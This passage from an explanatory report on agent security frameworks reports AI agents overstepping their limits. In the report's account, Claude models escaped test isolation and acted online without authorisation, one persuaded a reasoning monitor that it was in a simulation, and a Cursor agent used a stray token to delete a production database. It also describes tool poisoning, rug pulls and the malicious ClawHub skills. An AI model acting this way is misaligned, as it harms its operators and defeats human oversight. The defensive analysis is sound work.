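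Isolation also has limits. OpenAI's models escaped isolation through a previously unknown software flaw, which a check of the settings would not have found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. A correct baseline for that test would have included the open connection. Most working agents also need outside connections. The support agent, for example, can't answer customers from a sealed network.

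A permission check would not have helped much, because the models broke into systems nobody had given them access to. Action checks look more promising. Anthropic had run the tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and afterwards it tried several safeguards on the records. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents from the July report, and those in the automatic mode of its programming tool, Claude Code, would have blocked two. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards on cases it already knew, so they may catch a smaller share of new ones.

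### Which check would have caught each incident

| Incident | Inventory | Configuration check | Permission check | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No. The company knew it had Copilot. | No. The safeguards were on. | No, unless it examined combinations of access. | Possibly, but Microsoft's filter on answers failed. |
| Salesloft Drift | In part. It would have shown the connection. | Yes, by requiring approved network addresses. | In part. Narrower rights could have reduced the loss. | Not inside the agent, which the thieves bypassed. |
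| PocketOS | In part, if it covered credentials in files. | In part. It could have exposed the unsafe backups. | Yes, if it covered the token that the agent found. | Yes, if Railway had required a person to confirm. |
| Claude tests | No. Everyone knew about the tests. | Yes, if it tried the connection. | No. The models broke in without any rights. | Yes in most cases, depending on the monitor. |

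EchoLeak is the only one of the four for which no conventional check offers a clear answer. For Drift and PocketOS, ordinary identity hygiene would probably have sufficed: narrow rights, limits on where a token works, regular replacement, and no forgotten tokens in files. The Claude tests needed a closed network connection, which is an even older precaution. This counts heavily against the strong form of Tal's argument. The existing controls would have stretched to these cases, but the organisations involved had not applied them. NIST also regards existing identity standards as the right foundation for agents, the subject of a February 2026 concept paper mentioned in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

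A more defensible argument is that agents make old lapses more dangerous. The PocketOS token was in a file that an ordinary deployment script would never have opened, because nobody had programmed it to. The agent came across the token while looking for a way around an obstacle. Companies have always had forgotten credentials, but until recently, usually only intruders went looking for them.

None of the four documented incidents involved a short-lived agent. That is only weak evidence against Tal's concern, because a company that can't trace an agent can't publish a detailed account of what it did.

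### Governance or alignment

Tal also claims that when agents expose data, the failure is in governance over their actions, "not AI alignment or prompt hygiene". Alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues what its developers and users intend while avoiding harm. In its first report on the Claude tests, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It argued that the models had wrongly but perhaps reasonably believed they were in a simulation.

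In September Anthropic revised its explanation and now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to the "confession" in Crane's title, a list of broken rules that the agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the data.

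Anthropic bases its new view largely on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its record and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the test.

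Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats these rates with caution because the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, correctly this time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

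Both kinds of failure were present in the Claude tests. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm whatever the model was like, but because it was open, the outcome depended partly on the model. The two kinds of failure also interact. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's insistent claim that it was in a simulation. Poor alignment can therefore disable a governance measure at a company that relies on such a monitor.

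Tal's claim, "governance, not alignment", fits Drift, where the model played no part, better than it fits EchoLeak, where a filter against planted instructions failed. The claim is too simple as a description of what went wrong. It makes more sense as advice to a company that buys its models, because the company can't retrain Claude but can decide which tokens and connections Claude gets.

### How common incidents are

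The most widely quoted figure is from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, which found that 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the past year. The survey was conducted online in January 2026 and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The announcement contains no definition of an incident, so an agent that emailed the wrong colleague and one that deleted a database could both count.

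The Paypers makes clear that the damage figures cover only organisations that reported incidents. Of these, 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money, or about 40%, 28% and 23% of all respondents. None reported that their incidents had no material effect on the business. This is surprising if "incident" included minor mishaps, and may mean that respondents remembered or counted only the serious ones.

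A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published five days earlier, gives a lower figure. It reports that 47% of organizations had a security incident involving an agent in the past year and that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, another agent security company, commissioned it. The gap of 18 percentage points between two such similar surveys suggests that the result depends a good deal on the wording and on who answers. Both suggest that agent incidents are no longer rare, but neither shows how many of them an inventory or a narrower token would have prevented.

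The Token Security survey bears on Tal's point about agents that nobody can see. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, although 68% said they were highly confident in their view of the agents they had. Much of the Alliance's concern, however, is about the failure to retire agents. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for doing so, and many agents kept their permissions and credentials long after anyone needed them.

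## What the published security frameworks require for agents

Most of the precautions that would have helped in those four incidents are older than AI agents. To apply them with an AISPM tool, a company has to add them to the baseline the tool checks against. Microsoft and AWS write baselines for the services they sell, but neither can write a complete one for the support agent, because only the company that runs it knows that the job needs five of the 20 tools. The company can derive its own rules from the general requirements in published frameworks. Security staff can also cite the frameworks when a colleague asks why the other 15 tools have to be removed.

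### Kinds of framework

The frameworks do different jobs, as the 15 unneeded tools show.

A risk management process sets out how an organisation makes decisions. For an agent with more tools than it needs, the organisation would name someone accountable for the agent, work out what harm the extra tools could do, and either remove them or accept the risk in writing.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, calls this problem "excessive agency" and describes the harm it can cause.

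NIST's main control catalogue, SP 800-53, requires least privilege both for users and for the programs acting for them (AC-6).

Government guidance mixes all of these with explanations and scenarios, and usually binds nobody outside government.

Software can't apply any of these as written. AC-6 becomes a rule for the support agent only when someone writes down the agent's tasks and the tools they need. Documents differ a lot in how much of this work they leave to the reader. Some only name a risk. Others require an outcome, such as "agents have no more access than they need", without specifying a method. The most specific ones contain testable controls, which are conditions that two people inspecting the same agent would judge the same way once the company has filled in its own lists and limits.

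### NIST's process and its draft outcomes

A law firm's summary on Mondaq distinguishes three levels of NIST's work. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is about making AI trustworthy, the draft Cyber AI Profile describes cybersecurity outcomes, and a planned series of control overlays will cover implementation.

The AI RMF, published in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the support agent, governing would include deciding who may approve a new tool. Mapping would mean working out whom a wrong refund or a leaked record could hurt. The company would then measure how often such errors happen and manage the risk by acting on the results. The framework covers more than security, and it refers readers to other NIST frameworks for security risks. It does not specify which rights to give a service account.

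*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, also known as IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), addresses that question more directly. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework divides security work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and each function into numbered outcomes. The profile adds notes on AI to the outcomes under three headings. "Secure" covers an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resistance to attacks that use AI. Each note has a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3.

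The support agent belongs under "Secure", where customer service is one of the examples. Four outcomes bear on it directly:

- **PR.AA-01, priority 1.** AI systems have unique, traceable identities and credentials, so that the organisation can connect an action with the system that took it.
- **PR.AA-05, priority 1.** An agent has only the permissions its role requires. Megas and colleagues add that AI systems may need a new set of access policies because they can interact in unpredictable ways.
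- **PR.PS-05, priority 2.** If an agent can run arbitrary code, the organisation should in most cases restrict, isolate or supervise this ability, or remove it.
- **DE.CM-09, priority 1.** Monitoring tracks the actions that AI takes, and may also cover what goes into and comes out of the system.

The support agent fails PR.AA-05 because of its 15 extra tools. Whether it meets PR.AA-01 depends on whether any other program logs in with the same service account.

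The draft's guidance on inventories is oddly uneven. Under "Defend", the software inventory should include models, agents and keys, along with their integrations and permissions. Under "Secure", the draft notes only that standard practices apply to the same outcome and that embedded AI can be hard to spot. Read literally, the draft applies the fuller inventory to an agent that hunts for intruders but not to one that answers customers. The summary on Mondaq drops the distinction and presents the longer list as advice for everyone, which is more sensible than the draft.

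The phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" appears in a large share of the cells. This is a substantive judgement, and the four incidents mostly support it, but anyone configuring an agent still has to find out which practices apply.

The draft lists references beside each outcome, mainly controls from SP 800-53. The references for PR.PS-05 include CM-7(5), which requires an organisation to list the programs that may run, block all others, and review the list at a set interval. This is nearly a testable rule, but the organisation must fill in the list and the interval. Other references are less helpful. The draft's entry on least privilege cites only the supply chain risk from OWASP's list of ten risks for language models, and omits excessive agency, which is much closer to the subject.

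### The missing overlays for agents

An overlay selects the SP 800-53 controls that matter for one kind of system, so readers don't have to work out which controls achieve a given outcome. It also explains how those controls apply and can set some of the values that SP 800-53 leaves open. An overlay for agents could specify how often a company should review an agent's tool list, or how AC-6 (least privilege) applies to an agent that uses an employee's login.

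NIST (2025) announced a series of control overlays for AI in August 2025, with a concept paper that proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand or scores loan applications. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only this outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. Both agent overlays remain proposals.

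In the October update, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. Under the order, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". They don't have to change earlier documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

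Although "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, the order uses the term for the technology that US law already calls AI, so the new name doesn't change which systems the overlays will cover. But it does make the documents harder to find, because the COSIS page offers an outline with "AI" in its title. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

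The Cyber AI Profile has the same problem. NIST's project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, but it links to a draft with the old name. The page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows three working sessions from April and May 2026. NIST had planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, but the page has only the preliminary draft from December 2025.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. Frameworks for agents' permissions ranked third in importance. A risk management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from such frameworks, including Irregular, which built the tests that Claude models broke out of. The paper discloses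 this, and its independent reviewers looked specifically for signs of bias.

### Guidance from six agencies

Security agencies have so far published more detailed advice on agents than NIST has. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) sorts the risks into five categories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced the document on 1 May 2026, together with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

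**Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too many rights. In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted account. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them.

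**Design and configuration risks** include unvetted components, poor separation between systems, and permission checks that run only once, when the agent starts.

**Behaviour risks** cover agents that act in unexpected ways, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and data. One agent may treat another's mistake as correct and pass it on, or load a malicious tool whose name resembles a legitimate tool's.

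Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace a bad outcome to its cause, for example because several agents each made part of the decision and kept separate logs.

The risk categories overlap. To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs software updates. An insider outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies use this as an example of a behaviour risk, but the agent could delete the logs only because the organisation had given it write access to nearly everything. When choosing a fix, identifying the missing restriction matters more than identifying the category.

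In another scenario, similar to that of the support agent, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its rights, and the system decides at start-up what each component may do. After an attacker compromises the scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the start-up decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. Because the organisation hasn't separated its agents well, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. Taking over the earlier support agent would be simpler, since one account can both look up customers and pay refunds.

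The agencies recommend checking identity and permission for each request at a central point outside the agent. They also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and to be listed in a register of approved agents. Any agent or key not on the register would be denied access. They recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval, and that an agent be unable to change its own rights or write to the logs that record its actions.

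The agencies take a middle position on Tal's claim that existing frameworks can't be extended to cover agents. They want organisations to handle AI security within their ordinary cybersecurity programmes, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". But they accept that rules made for people don't always work for agents, and that fixed permission checks often miss the context in which an agent acts.

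The guidance contains long lists of measures with little indication of which to do first. Some are ordinary and easy to test, such as credentials that expire, while others are closer to research projects, such as scoring how far an agent deserves trust. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably.

### Threat lists and the Cloud Security Alliance's frameworks

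OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications has ten entries, starting with prompt injection. Others include poisoned data, leaks of sensitive information, compromised suppliers and unsafe handling of a model's output. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) summarises the entries and matches each to older kinds of web attack.

The sixth entry, excessive agency, is the most relevant to posture management. OWASP divides it into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and the support agent has all three. It has 15 tools it doesn't need, it can look up the records of all 40,000 customers although a ticket normally concerns one, and it can pay a refund without anyone's approval.

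Singh and colleagues match excessive agency with missing authorisation and missing authentication, two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration catalogue of software flaws. Neither fits the support agent well, because its account logs in properly and the company has authorised every tool it can call. The company authorised too much, and a scanner that looked only for missing checks would not detect that.

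OWASP has since published a separate list for agentic applications, dated 2026. Its entries include hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. The six agencies include this list in their further reading. In the main text, they mention only the older list, when they complain that existing frameworks concentrate on language models.

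The agencies' complaint also covers ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. ATLAS breaks attacks into individual techniques, which makes it more useful than a top-ten list for working out what an attacker would do next. It also lists countermeasures, several of which concern the permissions of agents and their tools. Megas and colleagues cited these in December 2025, so the agencies' description of ATLAS was partly out of date by May 2026.

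The Cloud Security Alliance offers two further frameworks. MAESTRO (2025) is a method for finding threats. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents, and its users look for threats within each layer and between layers. The AI Controls Matrix (2025) lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It extends the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services and comes with a questionnaire that companies can send to suppliers.

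### How specific each framework is

The table gives each framework's main point on four subjects. "Risk" means the framework identifies a danger, "outcome" means it specifies a result to achieve, and "control" means it contains something a company can test.

| Framework | Models and data | Agent identity and permissions | Tools | Actions at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Outcome: manage the risks of AI in general | Left to NIST's security frameworks | Left to NIST's security frameworks | Left to NIST's security frameworks |
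| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Outcome: track where data came from and keep tested backups | Outcome: traceable identities and least privilege | Outcome: limits on agents that run code | Outcome: monitor what AI does |
| NIST control overlays | Controls: outline for predictive AI only | Planned | Planned | Planned |
| Six-agency guidance | Risk: poisoned training data | Control: no access for agents or keys missing from the register | Control: approved list of tools and versions | Control: permission check for each request. Outcome: human approval of high-impact actions |
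| OWASP list for language models | Risk: poisoning and leaks | Risk: excessive agency | Risk: compromised plugins | Risk: unsafe handling of output |
| OWASP list for agents | Risk: poisoned memory | Risk: abuse of identity and privileges | Risk: misuse of tools | Risk: hijacked goals |
| MITRE ATLAS | Risk: techniques such as data poisoning | Outcome: restricted permissions for agents | Outcome: restricted permissions for tools | Outcome: logs of AI activity |
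| MAESTRO | Risk: threats to models and data | Risk: impersonated agents | Risk: misuse of tools | Risk: manipulated goals |
| AI Controls Matrix | Outcome: objectives for model and data security | Outcome: objectives for identity and access | Outcome: objectives for suppliers | Outcome: objectives for logging and monitoring |

Only the six-agency guidance has testable controls specifically for agents, and they are a minority of its recommendations. A vendor that advertises support for the AI RMF or an OWASP list has therefore written its own rules and linked them to the framework afterwards. The rules may be good, but the framework's name doesn't prove it, so a buyer should ask to see the exact test behind each one. AWS publishes these tests for its own rules.

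### Turning a requirement into a check

The six agencies recommend restricting an agent to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that these are secure. For the support agent, the check could work like this:

1. The person responsible for the agent writes down the five tools it needs, the approved version of each, and the date of its last security review.
2. The AISPM tool asks the agent's platform which tools the account can call, and in which versions. It gets 20 names.
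3. It compares the two lists and reports every tool that isn't approved. There are 15.
4. It reports any approved tool that is running in a different version. If the supplier updates the mail tool overnight, this produces a finding until someone reviews the update.
5. It reports any tool whose last review is older than the company allows, say 90 days.
6. It repeats the comparison every day, and whenever somebody connects a new tool.

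Steps 3 and 4 together test whether every connected tool is approved in the version being used. If an approved tool isn't connected, the agent may be unable to do its job, but this isn't a security finding.

The first step takes human judgement. If a hurried employee copies all 20 tools into the approved list, the check will pass and the agent will be no safer. Even a carefully chosen list would not stop the kettle email or reveal a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

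Software can check some requirements only after the company has interpreted them. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and they give "network egress" (data leaving the network) as an example. Every reply to a customer leaves the network, so if the company followed the recommendation literally, someone would have to approve about 200 emails a day and the agent would save little work. The company has to decide which emails and refunds are risky enough to need approval. Software can then check that the approval setting is on for them.

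The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This can't be checked automatically, because no setting records whether a task is low-risk. Software can calculate the maximum daily loss of $100,000 and label the customer records as personal data, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on the company's size, what the records contain and how quickly anyone would notice a mistake. On a strict reading, access to customer records probably violates the recommendation, and so would most agents that serve customers.

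An AISPM tool can check for evidence that somebody made the decision, such as a risk assessment signed by a responsible person, and raise a finding if the agent has gained tools since the assessment's date. This catches missing or outdated decisions, but a careless assessment with a valid signature would pass.

### Which framework to use

The six-agency guidance and SP 800-53, which is compulsory for US federal agencies, are the best starting points for writing the baseline. A company doesn't need to wait for NIST's agent overlays, because the SP 800-53 controls AC-6 and CM-7(5) already apply to programs as well as people. The overlays may change some details, but they are unlikely to reverse the requirement that an agent should have only the tools it needs.

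The Cyber AI Profile is more useful for comparing a whole security programme with a recognised list of outcomes and explaining the gaps to management. Its notes on AI are still a preliminary draft, but the numbered outcomes, such as PR.AA-05, come from the finished Cybersecurity Framework, so a company can build its reports around them now.

The AI RMF belongs earlier, when a company is deciding whether to use an agent and who will be accountable for it. That is also the time to decide whether $100,000 a day is a tolerable risk.

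Threat lists are most helpful to people who design tests. For the support agent, a team could write at least one attack for each applicable entry in OWASP's agentic list, then use ATLAS to make the attacks more realistic. MAESTRO is worth the extra effort mainly for multi-agent systems, where some threats lie between the layers. The AI Controls Matrix questionnaire suits a company that buys its agent and can't inspect the settings itself.

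Whichever documents a company uses, it should record the source and version beside each rule in its AISPM tool. NIST's drafts will change, and some have already changed their names. When a new version comes out, staff can then find the affected rules without reviewing the whole baseline.

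## Listing agents and vetting their tools

The daily check on the support agent's tools works only if the company knows that the agent exists and has good reason to trust the five tools it approved. The company can't assume either, because employees install agents on their own computers and some agents add new tools from public marketplaces.

### The inventory record

For a model, an inventory entry can stop at the name and version, the service that hosts it and the data behind it. An agent's entry also has to cover whose authority the agent uses, what it can do with that authority, and when it should stop. An entry for the support agent could look like this, with invented details such as the owner and the dates:

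| Field | Entry for the support agent | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support | Someone has to decide whether the company still needs the agent |
| Purpose | Answer customer tickets and pay refunds, about 200 tickets a day | A reviewer can only judge the tools against the job |
| Identity | One service account, which no other program uses | Logs can connect an action with this agent |
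| Credentials | Tokens for the mailbox, customer database and payment system, with the place and expiry date of each | Staff know what to revoke after a theft |
| Tools | 20 connected, five approved, each with its version and last review date | The daily check compares the two lists |
| Data sources | Customer email, 40,000 customer records, web pages | Outsiders write the emails and the web pages, so either could contain planted instructions |
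| Memory | None between tickets | Planted text could otherwise affect later tickets |
| Sub-agents | None | An agent that passes work to another can also pass on a planted instruction |
| Autonomy | Sends email and pays refunds up to $500 without approval | It shows where no person would catch a mistake |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it | A forgotten agent loses its access |

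Software can fill in some of these fields. According to Microsoft, when Defender finds an agent on an employee's computer, it records the agent's name and version, the device and user, the date the agent first appeared, any MCP servers it detects in the configuration, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. A person has to supply the agent's purpose and expiry date, because software can't determine them from a running program. Identifying the owner also takes some judgment, since the person at the computer may only be trying the agent out for another team.

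The expiry date is easy to leave out, but without one, a forgotten agent keeps its tokens until somebody remembers to remove them. The support agent's account has an expiry date, so it will stop working at the end of March even if everyone has forgotten about it.

A company also has to decide what counts as one agent. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. Microsoft explains that a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop therefore gets a single entry. This keeps the list short, but the 15 projects may use different instructions and tools. To check the tools, the company needs a separate record for each different set-up.

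### Ways of finding agents

No single source lists every agent, so a company has to combine several.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform registries, the lists kept by services for building agents | Agents on that platform, often with their owners and tools | Agents on other platforms and most local agents |
| Cloud interfaces, which report what runs in a company's cloud accounts | Agents on rented servers, including unapproved ones | Agents on laptops or in office software, and agents that start and stop between two readings |
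| Identity logs, which record logins and the use of tokens | Agents with their own accounts, even short-lived ones | Agents that use an employee's login |
| Network gateways, which handle the company's internet traffic | Unapproved programs that call outside models | Agents on a supplier's servers, and models that run entirely on a laptop |
| Scans of employees' machines | Familiar types of local agent, with some of their settings | Machines without the scanner, unfamiliar agents, and everything in the cloud |

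Registries usually have the fullest records. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, can list agents from other suppliers' platforms, such as Salesforce and Databricks, with their origin, owner and tools, once an administrator has connected each platform. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the product's launch in May. The figure does not show how many agents were unregistered.

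Local agents such as Cursor, the tool that deleted the PocketOS database, are harder to find because they run on an employee's computer with the employee's permissions. In an identity log, what they do under the employee's login looks like the employee's own work. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that Microsoft is therefore extending its agent identities to local agents, including previously unknown ones that its sensors discover. Logs could then distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

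Scanning the machines is the more direct method, and its coverage has grown quickly. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) began by scanning for one type of agent, OpenClaw on Windows. In October it announced 35 more types, bringing the total to 60, according to Help Net Security. According to Microsoft's June documentation, the scan requires Windows, a higher-tier Defender licence and Microsoft's own antivirus in active mode, although a Microsoft blog post also mentions macOS. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's business customers, says companies that protect their machines with another vendor's software can't use the feature. Those companies need a similar scan from that vendor.

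A daily scan can miss short-lived agents. The best source for listing them is the platform that starts them, because it has to create each agent and give it credentials. Identity logs are the next best source, provided each agent has its own identity rather than a shared account.

Employees create low-code agents by filling in forms inside office software, which leaves no server or code repository to scan. The platform's own registry is often the only reliable list, and access to it can depend on a licence. Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* says customers must buy particular licences and opt in to preview features before Defender will list these agents. Microsoft later announced that from 1 July 2026 it would disable discovery and posture checks for Copilot Studio and Foundry agents at organisations without an Agent 365 licence. Those organisations'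 agents could then disappear from the inventory while still running.

Network monitoring can catch some of the rest. Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview* describes a Microsoft service, available since 31 March 2026, that detects unmanaged AI use in network traffic. The service can show that a computer is calling an outside model, but staff would still have to find out whether the call came from an agent or from a person using a chat window.

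### Agents that a tool finds but does not assess

An agent can appear in an inventory without anyone having checked its settings. Microsoft's documentation shows how uneven these checks can be and how fast they change.

In April 2026, Microsoft's inventory covered agents from Copilot Studio, Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It included security recommendations for Foundry agents but offered only discovery for Copilot Studio agents, and customers had to query a separate database to find bad settings in the latter.

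By June, Microsoft had added local agents to the inventory, but again only for discovery and investigation. According to its documentation, Defender provided no posture assessment or alerts for them. A company could therefore have had a list of every copy of Claude Code on its laptops but no findings about how employees had set them up. An overview from the same month describes ready-made queries that look for misconfigurations and excessive permissions in all agents managed through Agent 365, which Microsoft says include local agents on supported machines. These queries help, but someone has to run them and interpret the results.

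On 17 November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of posture assessment for agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude. Once a customer connects these platforms to Agent 365, the agents appear beside those from Copilot Studio and Foundry, with risk assessments and recommendations. The announcement also extended runtime protection for local agents on Windows.

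The major cloud platforms have largely caught up with one another within seven months, at least for customers with the right licence and preview features. Buyers of a posture management product should ask, for each type of agent they use, whether the product finds it, checks its settings and can block its actions. Adding the date of the last assessment to each inventory record also helps, because otherwise an agent that passed every check looks the same as one that was never checked.

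### Estimating how many agents are missing

Suppose a company's registry lists 60 agents, its identity logs show 50, and 30 appear in both. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different agents. The company can also use the overlap to estimate how many agents are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

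The registry contains 30 of the 50 agents in the identity logs, which is 60%. If those 50 are typical, the registry contains about 60% of all the company's agents. Its 60 entries then point to a total of

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

and about 20 agents are on neither list. Numbers this small leave a lot to chance. Even under ideal conditions, a standard approximation puts the total between roughly 84 and 115 with 95% confidence, so anywhere from 4 to 35 agents could be missing.

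The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that agents in the registry are as likely as other agents to appear in the logs. In practice they are probably more likely to appear. An agent that the IT department sets up properly tends to get both a registry entry and its own account, while one that an employee installed quietly may have neither. The extra overlap makes the estimate too low. If the company had 150 agents, independent lists of 60 and 50 would share about 20. If they share 30 because official agents are more likely to be on both, the formula gives a total of 100, which implies that 20 agents are on neither list when the true number is 70.

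The estimate can also be too high. A cloud registry and a scan of laptops cover mostly different agents, so they might share only two entries and produce an absurd total of 1,500. Poor matching also inflates the result. If some agents have different names in the two lists and staff recognise only 25 of the 30 matches, the estimate rises to 120. Both lists should cover the same period and count agents in the same way, which takes some work if one list treats 15 Claude Code projects as a single agent.

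A third source, such as a network gateway, provides a rough test of the estimate of 100 agents. If the 80 known agents are 80% of the total, about 80% of the agents the gateway detects should already be on one of the lists. If only half are, the company probably has many more than 20 left to find. The estimate leaves out agents that none of the sources can detect, so it is safer to treat 100 as a likely minimum.

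Counts of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, can depend heavily on where one looks. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources, concluded that none was adequate alone, and confirmed 640 working servers on the public internet in July 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used only two search engines and confirmed 7,973. The search company Censys had counted more than 21,000 by May, according to Padilla. The three counts used different search terms and criteria for what qualifies as a server, and searching more sources evidently doesn't guarantee finding more servers.

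### How a tool can turn against its user

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of permitted inputs. The model reads the description to decide when to call the tool and what to send it. Whoever writes the description can therefore put text in the model's context.

A dishonest supplier can hide instructions in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. For example, the description of a support agent's tool for fetching web pages might include an instruction to attach the customer's record to every request "for better results". The tool would fetch pages as promised, but its operator would also receive customer data. An employee who approved the tool from its name in a menu might never have seen the instruction.

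The operator of a server can change a tool's description the day after the company approves it, so reading it carefully before approval isn't enough. Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. The support agent would receive the new text the next time it requested the server's list of tools, and nobody would notice unless the company compared it with the old version.

Some tools also come as packages that run on the company's own machines. A malicious package can read files and steal passwords as soon as somebody installs it, without manipulating the model.

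A tool that works as described can still be dangerous if its server has no authentication. If the support agent looks up customers through an MCP server that accepts requests from anyone, a stranger who found the address could query all 40,000 records directly, and the agent's logs would not record those queries.

### The attack on OpenClaw's skill registry

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can work with files, email and online accounts. Users extend it with skills downloaded from a marketplace called ClawHub. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from tools, which are programs the agent can run. A skill is a written description of how to reach some goal with tools, though it can include programs of its own.

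In early 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the site with help from an OpenClaw agent, and checked every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of the skills, about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign.

The main campaign tricked users into installing malware. A skill offered something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos, and its instructions listed another program as a "prerequisite". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which many virus scanners can't open. Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, malware that takes passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files. Among the few skills that worked differently, two contained a working search function for a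 prediction market, with a line in the middle of the code that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which stores credentials, to an outside address.

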